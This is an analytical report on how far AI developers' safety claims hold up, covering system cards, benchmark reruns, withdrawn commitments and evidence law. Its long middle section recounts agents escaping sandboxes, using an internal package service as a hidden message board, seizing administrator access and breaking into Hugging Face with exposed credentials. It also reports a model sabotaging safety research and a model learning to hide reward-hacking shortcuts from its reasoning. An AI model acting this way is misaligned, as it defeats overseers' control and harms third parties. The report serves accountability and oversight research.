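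Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed unfavourable results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card includes tests by the UK's AI institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula's summary gives this increase without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell from it how common the behaviour was. According to the reviewers, the card also shows that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking hidden instructions and handling the risk of self-harm. The reviewers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

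Simula's reviewers also objected to the hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI systems. That criticism fits the first version of the card better than the corrected one. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the card to describe a safeguard that hands the request to an Opus model, and said the measure no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. The reviewers studied documents and did not test the models, so their findings are limited to what a careful reader can confirm.

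### Do companies show that they keep their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

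A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence from the company, not that the company broke its promise. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company might have good security reasons for saying little about how it guards its model weights. Some of the companies also largely do not develop their own models.

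Later evidence supports this caution. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed measures against the theft of weights, and they attribute the improvement over the White House study partly to new disclosures that companies made for the Index. The two samples only partly overlap, but at least some of the earlier zeros seem to have come from companies that disclosed nothing on the subject until someone asked a specific question.

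High scores need the same caution. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company that described a programme against insider threats in enough detail got the point, and nobody checked that the programme existed. OpenAI's 83.3% therefore measures how much compliance it had reported publicly.

The *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 draws on a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute compiled material on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits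 or a clear statement of who could stop a release. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own.

Some of the grades rest on evidence that companies do not control, including press investigations and standard safety benchmarks run by Stanford and others. Much of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Institute sent each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

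The five companies that answered also have the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.88 to 0.87. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives graders more evidence of good practice, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 headings. Another heading is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a policy position that has little bearing on whether its safety claims are accurate. The grades can help readers find gaps in what companies have published, but a B- for a framework is weak evidence that staff follow it.

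### What happens when someone else runs the test?

Outsiders can check a published score most directly by rerunning the test. At launch, most scores for leading models come from their developers, and independent verification follows weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). By then, customers and journalists may have formed their opinions.

Outsiders can more easily rerun tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the developers' own reports seldom include third-party evaluations. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 such reports and found third-party evaluations in only eight. In comparisons with rival models, 22 reports copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, while eight reran the rivals under one common setup. Copying scores can spread an error in one company's self-report into the comparisons of several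 others.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of scores from different parties, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, so no comparison was possible. In 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, a broader group, only 7.2% differed by that much. The rate of disagreement evidently depends heavily on which results one treats as comparable.

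A gap of that size also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misreported a score. Reuel and colleagues apply the same threshold to every benchmark, whatever its length, and make no allowance for chance. If a test has 200 questions and a model has an even chance of answering each one correctly, two accurately reported runs will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. Differences in instructions or answer-length limits can widen the gap further.

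Developers seldom publish enough to show which explanation is right. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 combinations that both the developer and an outside party had reported, to see whether each had recorded the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The outside parties had recorded only 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers had recorded none.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Mai and Liang (2024), who found that third-party evaluations often gave substantially lower scores than developers' own. Developers frequently used non-standard prompts, which can draw better answers out of a model. But this pattern may not hold for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers have reason to prompt a model skilfully when they want to impress customers, but to try less hard when they want to show that it can't help with a weapon. Outsiders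 who rerun a danger test might therefore get a higher score than the developer did.

When a developer's results and an outsider's disagree, the difference can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 model put it level with American models released about two months earlier. In 2026, tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of scores may both be accurate, because CAISI included benchmarks that are not public, and a model can do better on public tests that its developer had in view during training than on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that other independent measurements show a roughly constant gap between Chinese and American models, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own.

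A rerun can also mislead if the outsider tests a different model from the one the developer tested. In 2025, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard, so anyone who tested the released version was not checking the model that earned the leaderboard score.

### Why is the rate of false claims unknown?

Outside researchers can assess whether a developer's safety claims are supported, complete and reproducible, but none of these properties is the same as truth. A developer can document one test perfectly and omit three others that went badly, or describe its monitoring truthfully and publish no evidence for it.

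Mahule's figures put little limit on how many safety claims could be false. Even if every well-supported safety claim in the sample is true, the share of false claims could be anywhere from zero to 73.7%, because the remaining claims could all be true or all be false. Chaudhury's 21% limits the range even less, because a claim that an outsider could verify may still turn out to be false when somebody checks it.

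Reruns test whether a result is right, but only for claims that outsiders can check, and developers have the most reason to be careful with those. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 100 safety claims. Outsiders can check 25 of them and find one false, a rate of 4%. The other 75 depend on internal records, and 15 of them are false, a rate of 20%. The overall rate is 16%, four times what the outsiders observed, and more reruns would not reveal the difference.

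Even if a regulator knew how often safety claims hold up overall, it would not know how much more likely developers are to say a safeguard works when it does than when it doesn't. To work that out, it would also need to find failures that nobody has reported. Researchers could estimate this likelihood ratio by choosing claims at random, including claims about internal monitoring and procedure, and checking each against the developer's records and fresh tests. Studies so far have relied on published documents, companies' voluntary answers, and tests of models that outsiders could use.

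## When have developers' statements conflicted with events or with each other?

The best-documented conflict between a developer's safety claims and events began in May 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training found ways out of their sandboxes. In July, agents being tested attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, OpenAI later published a dated account of the two months before the attack, and California's attorney general sued. Outsiders can therefore compare OpenAI's public statements with events inside the company, which is rarely possible with AI developers.

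### What OpenAI had said about its testing

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. According to the state, OpenAI said that it had "robust monitoring of its models", that it tested them in sandboxes "sufficiently fortified to prevent the models from breaking out", and that it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". These quotations are the state's wording, not OpenAI's. OpenAI's own wording will matter because constant oversight is a much stronger promise than robust monitoring.

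Some of OpenAI's assurances are too vague for events to contradict, such as the statement "We build for safety at every step" in the introduction to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its claims about monitoring are more specific. California alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Arntz (2026) adds detail in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, reporting that the state says OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not watch its models' reasoning live in the training and testing environments where the trouble occurred.

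### From the first escape to the attack

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the attack comes from the technical report OpenAI published after its internal review. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents inside them could fetch ordinary software packages through a shared internal service. On 8 May, an agent that could not finish its task without a blocked file tried and failed to reach the internet through that service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Agents in separate tests found such notes and began to use the service as a message board.

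By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet through a flaw in the service. Others that had permission to browse misused it by finding login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and using them to create material on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. At about the same time, an internal team saw some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

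A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and responders discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down, withdrew a login that many tests had shared and blocked the weak points they had found. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

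The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used additional exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break into its production servers, and copied some of its private code. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, also took part. California says about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Citing the complaint, Arntz reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions and that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks of full-time work to repair the damage.

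OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, because testers can't tell how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But it left only the sandbox and the monitoring as protection, and OpenAI had allegedly assured the public about both.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told the police but did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff investigating it on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that AI agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already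 replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and how it changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. After describing how the models had broken into Hugging Face, it added: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack itself, but according to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which the company treats as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The alert came six days after that break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's staff found evidence connecting the two intrusions but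 needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection.

The state's version, in which OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, also conflicts with the technical report. OpenAI's responders had known since 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, but not that agents had gone on to attack another company. Whether OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on which event one means and whose knowledge counts. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Whoever drafted a public assurance in June could have believed it while colleagues on call were looking at evidence against it.

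The July post also stated that OpenAI's benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". That may be a fair account of what the engineers intended, but it was wrong about how well the isolation worked, since agents had been getting out since May. A heading in the technical report similarly states that cybersecurity evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment", although the pages that follow describe a login shared across many tests, an administrator takeover and repeated escapes.

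A week later, OpenAI revised its description of the experimental model. The first post had called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests it was headed for release. On 28 July the company said the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in attacking Hugging Face. According to the technical report, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material left over from the earlier intrusion. That model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next release, although OpenAI says it had different final training. This is consistent with the 28 July statement, which covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

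None of the July posts mentions the escapes in May and June. OpenAI gave its unfinished review as its reason for saying little. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put off journalists' questions for that reason, and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had since published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its post. OpenAI did not need a finished review to mention the 27 June alarm and the 5 July takeover, because it already knew about them, though there is a good case for waiting in general, since early accounts of a security incident often contain errors.

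The later technical report was far more damaging than the posts. In it, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also has systems that look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Sept 2026 Update*, by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, points to the company's acknowledgment in the report that these systems "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The campaign also quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

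OpenAI says in the technical report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the company had a working monitor and left it off in the tests that most needed it. But OpenAI made this claim about its own safeguard after the event, when it already knew what the behaviour was. Catching that behaviour among thousands of harmless test runs, without knowing what to look for, would be harder.

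In August, the company asked California's legislators to go beyond incident reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, according to Fortune (2026). The proposal is reasonable and may well be sincere. But in making it, the company also acknowledged that developers could not be counted on to do such monitoring unprompted, although it had allegedly told the public that it was already doing so.

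### The count of other incidents

On 28 July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. Four accounts were connected with the Hugging Face attack and "a few" with other tests. OpenAI said that, "based on our review to date", it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale.

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of further incidents, in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also lists two incidents that the press attributed to Anthropic's models: a false report to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved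 murder, and access to the State of Georgia's paywalled vote-count data. The nonprofits say that developers went from investigating dozens of such events to thousands. That count covers several companies and presumably events of very different seriousness, so it can't be compared with any of OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI published its six further incidents in September, and by mid-November California was alleging that the company had admitted to more than 80 losses of control. (The figure is "over 80" in the state's complaint and "at least 80" in its press release, as Headwaters Wire points out.) OpenAI's July statement could have been accurate, since it covered only what the company had found by then and a narrower kind of event. But a phrase like "to date" does little to keep readers from being misled, because they remember that the company found a few cases and forget that it was still looking.

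### California's suit and OpenAI's reply

The attorney general's office opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Duball. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. The suit followed on 16 November.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, under which a court can order someone to stop an activity that endangers the community. The state wants safer testing and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It objects to OpenAI's testing and assurances, and also says the company obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

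*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". The company pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new process for disclosing incidents. It objected that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

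The objection has some support. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left the models outside a sandbox. It considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But the rest of the reply concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, not whether its earlier assurances were true.

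OpenAI and the state agree on more of the facts than the language of the complaint suggests. OpenAI accepts that agents escaped, that staff saw warning signs and let tests continue, and that its reasoning monitors were off. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI had promised. *Not For Private Gain*'s update says that the Preparedness Framework covers models the company deploys internally. OpenAI could argue that a prototype in a sandbox is being tested, not deployed, so the monitoring commitment never applied to it. The state could answer that ordinary readers of an assurance about monitoring would not expect such an exception. Deciding who is right requires the original wording and dates of the assurances. The dates matter because an assurance from 2025 may have been true when OpenAI gave it, while one from late June 2026 could hardly have been.

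Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorney general's office can yet check the figure of 80 or the allegation of obstruction. The law of evidence determines whether a court may treat the figure as OpenAI's admission.

### Promises that companies took back

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment it had made in 2023 from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There is no similar dispute about the facts in this case. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. It offered regular public reports on risk and published safety goals instead.

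That argument may be correct, but most of it was available in 2023, when Anthropic already had well-funded rivals. The company had much less to lose by stopping when its models were far from dangerous than when they approached the thresholds in the policy. A promise that it can cancel at that point is some evidence of its present intentions, but little evidence of what it will do in the situation the promise was written for.

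In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly, and the original policy was never a contract. Quietly ignoring the policy would have been worse and much harder to detect. Some readers probably thought the old policy was more permanent than it was, but they were not deceived about what it contained.

The retreat also appears to conflict with what companies say in public. KQED reports that Anthropic and the other developers that weakened their pledges to pause were still suggesting they were open to the idea. These positions can be consistent, since a developer can refuse to stop alone but offer to stop if everyone else does. But that offer requires nothing of the developer until its rivals agree, so a company that doubts they ever will can make it without expecting to have to stop.

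In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older framework. In the older one, OpenAI commits to stop further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of ability in areas such as hacking, and to have third parties test its models and safeguards. The newer one has no commitment to stop, applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, and says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework remains in force, so OpenAI has not formally withdrawn any commitments. Critics worry that the law attaches penalties only to the weaker document, which casts doubt on how seriously the company takes the stronger one.

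OpenAI had also planned to update the older framework before any model reached the critical level, because the framework did not yet set out safeguards for such models. By August 2026, the company had made a preliminary judgment that Astra might have critical hacking ability, but the framework still dated from April 2025. On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards, promised to update the framework and said it would slow training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The campaign credits OpenAI with recognising the problem, but objects that the company was improvising standards just when it needed them. OpenAI had also promised in the framework to review it at least once a year. The lack of a new version doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that promise, since staff may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged.

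### A safeguard with a gap, and a penalty in the wrong place

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to the same group as the social network X. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on its platform from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then gave the separate Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In February, Reuters reported that the chatbot had produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when they said the person had not consented.

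Reuters also found that the public account was no longer producing such images in the same quantities, so the announcement was roughly right about the product it named. But its readers had been worried about Grok as a whole, and few would have thought to ask which version the measures covered. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and sent a stock reply accusing the media of lying. A developer with a good explanation, such as a phased introduction, would have had good reason to give it.

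By contrast, Google disclosed a training error in October 2026 that nobody outside the company could have discovered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reports that staff had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's practice is not to penalise this reasoning, because a model that is penalised for admitting to a shortcut may learn not to mention it.

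Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If Google had published only the first number, it would have been accurate, but readers would have thought the model had improved more than it had. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have made the same mistake. This matters for OpenAI's plan to prevent another escape partly by monitoring reasoning, because that monitoring depends on how reliably the model writes down what it is doing.

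Before Google's staff found the error, they could have said in good faith that they never penalised written reasoning, but this would have been false for that run. The disclosure is good evidence that the mistake happened, since Google would have gained little by inventing it. It also partly serves Google's interests, because it supports the case for the company's own policy and makes its researchers look careful. Only Google can confirm that it found every run with the same fault.

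### Sorting the conflicts

The cases differ in what the speaker knew and in how far anyone outside can prove it.

| Statement | What conflicts with it | Kind of conflict | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI kept experimental tests under constant oversight | Its reasoning monitors were off in the tests that led to the attack | False when made, if the promise covered those tests | OpenAI concedes the monitors were off; California alleges that the assurance misled people |
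| OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came after Hugging Face's announcement | True but incomplete | OpenAI's later report shows it |
| OpenAI had found "a small number" of other cases by late July | Six more incidents in September, over 80 alleged in November | Overtaken by events, perhaps incomplete | OpenAI published the six; the 80 is an allegation |
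| OpenAI would update its framework before a model reached critical ability | Astra may have got there first | Overtaken by events | OpenAI's August announcement, as critics describe it |
| Anthropic would pause if its safety measures fell behind | It dropped the commitment in February 2026 | Promise withdrawn | Both policies are public |
| X had stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs | The separate chatbot still did so | True but incomplete | Reuters's own tests |
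| Google does not penalise written reasoning | One training run did | Honest mistake | Google's word |

Only the statement in the first row might be a plain falsehood, and that depends on sentences and dates that the parties have yet to argue over in court. No public evidence shows that any of the speakers knew a statement was false. If Gallagher's inference from the release dates is correct, Google's statement about Deep Think could also belong in the first category, but the dates alone don't prove it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't fit the table because the two sides disagree about what OpenAI's rule meant.

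Two of the categories, statements overtaken by later findings and incomplete statements, can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's statement belongs in the first if the company had not yet examined the logs of its other tests in July, but in the second if somebody had examined them and left the results out. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened. A company can also keep a statement in the first, more innocent category by investigating slowly.

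These kinds of conflict call for different responses, and calling them all "broken promises" hides the differences. Anthropic's reversal is a reason to discount any voluntary commitment that becomes hard to keep just when it matters, but not a reason to doubt Anthropic's test results. Google's error is a reason to ask every developer, including scrupulous ones, how it would notice a fault in its own training. The Grok announcement and OpenAI's July posts suggest that readers look for words that limit a claim, such as "direct", "to date" or the name of one product, and ask what those words exclude.

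### Why open companies look worse

Nearly all the evidence that contradicts OpenAI's early statements comes from OpenAI itself. Its technical report is the source for the May escapes, the 27 June decision to let a test continue, and what the 19 July alert was actually about. A developer that published only three paragraphs about an escape would have left critics with almost nothing to compare. Google appears in the table only because it disclosed its training error.

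A developer that publishes less can look more reliable than one that makes fewer false statements, because critics can check less of what it says. For example, two developers might each make 100 statements about their internal testing. If ten of the first developer's statements are false and it publishes enough for critics to check half of its statements, they might find five errors. If 30 of the second developer's are false but critics can check only ten statements, they might find three. The second developer would have made three times as many false statements but have fewer known errors. Critics also skew the record by paying most attention to the best-known companies.

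A developer's disclosure is also weaker evidence of candour when the facts were likely to come out anyway. By the time OpenAI named itself on 21 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI's role would probably have become known within weeks, so the announcement is weak evidence of how the company treats incidents that leave no traces outside its own systems. Its account of what happened in May is better evidence, because those events were recorded mainly in its own logs. Even then, OpenAI knew that METR and the research group Redwood Research were examining the models' behaviour and would publish their findings.

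Companies could be compared more fairly using events that come to light whether or not the developer cooperates, such as attacks that victims detect, tests that reporters can run on a public product, or documents that a court orders a company to produce. These events are a small and unrepresentative share of what goes wrong, since an escape that harms nobody outside the company has no victim to report it. But using them gives a secretive developer no advantage over an open one. If regulators instead punish companies for the incidents they volunteer, the next developer that finds 80 incidents in its logs will have a reason to stop counting them.

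## How does the law of evidence treat a company's own statements?

In an American trial, a judge decides whether the parties may use a statement before anyone decides how far to believe it. The main obstacle to using a system card, blog post or interview is the rule against *hearsay*, meaning statements made outside the court proceeding and offered to prove that their content is true. The rule generally stops a developer from using its own system card to prove that its model is safe, but it does not stop the developer's opponents from using the same card to prove that the model is dangerous.

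### Why a party's own words escape the hearsay rule

*Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), which includes the drafting committee's notes on the Federal Rules of Evidence, explains why the committee distrusted hearsay. A person may misperceive an event, misremember it or describe it misleadingly. Courts try to expose these faults by having witnesses testify in person, under oath, and answer the other side's questions in cross-examination. If an engineer testifies that monitoring was on, a lawyer can ask which monitor, who read its alerts and how the engineer knows, but no one can ask those questions of a blog post that makes the same claim.

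A statement is hearsay only when a party offers it for its truth. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising constant oversight of its tests. To prove that, the state has to show that OpenAI made the promise, not that the promise was true, so the hearsay rule does not exclude it. But the state wants the court to believe the alleged statement that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so it is offering that statement for its truth.

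Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. Lawyers call such a statement an *admission*. The treatise section *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* gives the usual explanation, which is that hearsay is objectionable mainly because the opposing party cannot cross-examine the speaker, and a party "does not need to cross-examine himself". A company can call its own staff to explain a statement used against it.

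Courts therefore allow admissions as evidence because that is fair between opponents, not because admissions are reliable. The drafting committee wrote in its 1972 note: "No guarantee of trustworthiness is required". The speaker may be giving an opinion, may lack first-hand knowledge, and need not have been speaking against the party's interest. In 2011 the rule-makers dropped the word "admissions" from the rule's heading, partly because a statement can qualify even if it "admitted nothing". An opponent can thus use a developer's positive claims about its system as well as its admissions of fault.

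A paper on the U.S. Courts website argues that most admissions are reliable anyway, because they usually go against the party's interest and rest on the party's own knowledge. This reasoning fits a driver who says "I never saw the light" better than a spokesperson who repeats a manager's summary of an engineer's report. Both statements are admissible, but the spokesperson's deserves less weight because it has passed through two other people.

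The test of relevance is also easy to pass. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than exactly 1 meets that standard. A judge can exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the risk that it will mislead or prejudice a jury, but courts still admit a great deal of weak evidence. Civil courts in most EU countries have no comparable rule against hearsay, so judges there go more directly to deciding how much weight to give the evidence.

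### Who speaks for a company?

Companies speak only through people, so much of the argument over admissions is about whose words count as the company's. Rule 801(d)(2) has five parts in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed with amendments to December 2024.

Part (A) covers the party's own statement. A system card or safety framework that a developer publishes in its own name fits here most naturally.

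Part (B) covers statements by others that the party adopted. If a developer publishes an outside tester's findings and writes that it agrees with them, an opponent can use them as the developer's own statements. It is less clear whether merely mentioning a report counts as adopting it. OpenAI has cited the independent report it commissioned as proof of its openness, but that does not mean it accepts every finding. Silence can also count as adoption, on the theory that a person would normally deny a false accusation. That inference is weak for a company whose lawyers have told it to say nothing.

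Part (C) covers statements by anyone the party authorised to speak on the subject, such as a press officer or a lawyer answering a regulator. The statement can be internal. According to the 1972 note, a party's books and records can be used against it even if it never meant to show them to anyone, so a developer's internal incident register can become evidence.

Part (D) matters most for AI developers. It covers statements that employees make, while still employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs. Courts used to ask whether the employer had authorised the employee to make the statement, but the committee observed that few employers hire people to make damaging statements. Under the present rule, if a monitoring engineer writes to a colleague, "The alerts have been off since Tuesday," an opponent can offer that message against the company even though nobody authorised it. The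 message would probably not qualify if a recruiter had written it, since alerts are not part of a recruiter's job, or if the engineer had written it a month after resigning.

The California Attorney General quotes a warning by "current and former employees of OpenAI" that AI could bring "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Under the federal rule, that warning would count as OpenAI's statement only insofar as it came from current employees whose jobs included assessing such risks.

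Part (E) covers statements that a co-conspirator makes during the conspiracy and to further it, and a Senate committee understood this to include partners in a lawful joint venture. Outside such arrangements, a plaintiff can't use one developer's admission against another under this rule. For example, Anthropic's statement that its models are hard to control couldn't be used to prove that Google's models are too.

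The rule also gives companies some protection. A speaker's claim to represent the company is not enough on its own to prove that they do. Once a court has admitted an employee's or spokesperson's statement, Rule 806 lets the company attack that person's credibility as if they had testified, so a developer could argue that its own engineer was careless or ill-informed. But a 2024 amendment makes it harder for companies to escape old statements by reorganising. If a later company's liability derives directly from an earlier company's, statements that would be admissible against the earlier company are also admissible against the later one.

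### California's narrower rule for employees

California's suit against OpenAI and the nonprofits' suit against five developers are both in San Francisco Superior Court, where state evidence law applies. Section 1220 of the state's Evidence Code, as California Globe summarises it, admits a party's own statement as evidence against that party. OpenAI's engineers are not parties, so an opponent who wants to use an engineer's words against the company must usually show that it adopted them or, under section 1222, that it had authorised the engineer to make statements for it on the subject.

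California has no general equivalent of the federal rule for employees. An engineer whose job is to watch for alerts does not necessarily have authority to speak for the company about them. The authority must also exist before the statement, as the California treatise section *Exception—Party's authorized admission* explains, so a company does not authorise a remark under section 1222 by failing to object later. In *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics* (1997), however, a California appeals court accepted that senior executives can have authority to speak for a company because of their high position, without express permission for each remark.

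Internal messages may also fall outside Section 1222. The section requires authority to make statements "for" the party, and the federal committee thought this wording might cover only statements made to outsiders. On that reading, a note from one OpenAI engineer to another would not qualify, even if both had authority to brief the press.

California's lawyers could still offer such a note to show that the company had been warned, because that use does not depend on the warning being true. They could also call the engineer as a witness. If the engineer's testimony contradicted the note, section 1235 would let the court treat the note as evidence of the facts in it, because the engineer would be present to explain the change.

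Federal law has been moving the same way. The previous federal rule allowed this use of a witness's earlier inconsistent statement only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent Congress an amendment that would remove this condition from 1 December. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* points out that parties could use such statements to prove facts, not just to make a witness look unreliable. In AI cases, the change would help most with witnesses whose words do not count as the company's, such as former employees who wrote one thing in a chat and testify to another.

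### Admissions, statements against interest and judicial admissions

Lawyers use similar names for three kinds of statement that have very different effects.

| | Admission | Statement against interest | Judicial admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The opposing party, or someone whose words count as its own | Anyone | A party, formally, in the lawsuit itself |
| Must the speaker be unavailable to testify? | No | Yes | No |
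| Must it have hurt the speaker when made? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can use it | Only an opponent | Either side | Usually the opponent |
| Can the party dispute it later? | Yes | Yes | Generally not, unless the court allows a withdrawal |

Rule 804(b)(3) is the only one of these rules based on the idea that people do not invent facts that harm them. It admits a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial, property or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The harm must fall on the speaker, and an engineer who writes "our sandbox is leaking" may hurt the company's interests without hurting their own. They might even be praised for vigilance. If that engineer later died, the company's opponent could more easily use the message as an employee's admission than as a statement against interest.

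Judicial admissions are formal concessions that settle a point in a case. Parties can make them in an answer to a complaint, an agreed statement of facts or a reply to a formal request to admit something, for example. OpenAI's published technical report is an ordinary admission, so the company could still tell a court that a passage in it was mistaken. If OpenAI conceded in its answer to California's complaint that agents had escaped in May, the state would no longer need to prove it.

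### One system card, offered by each side

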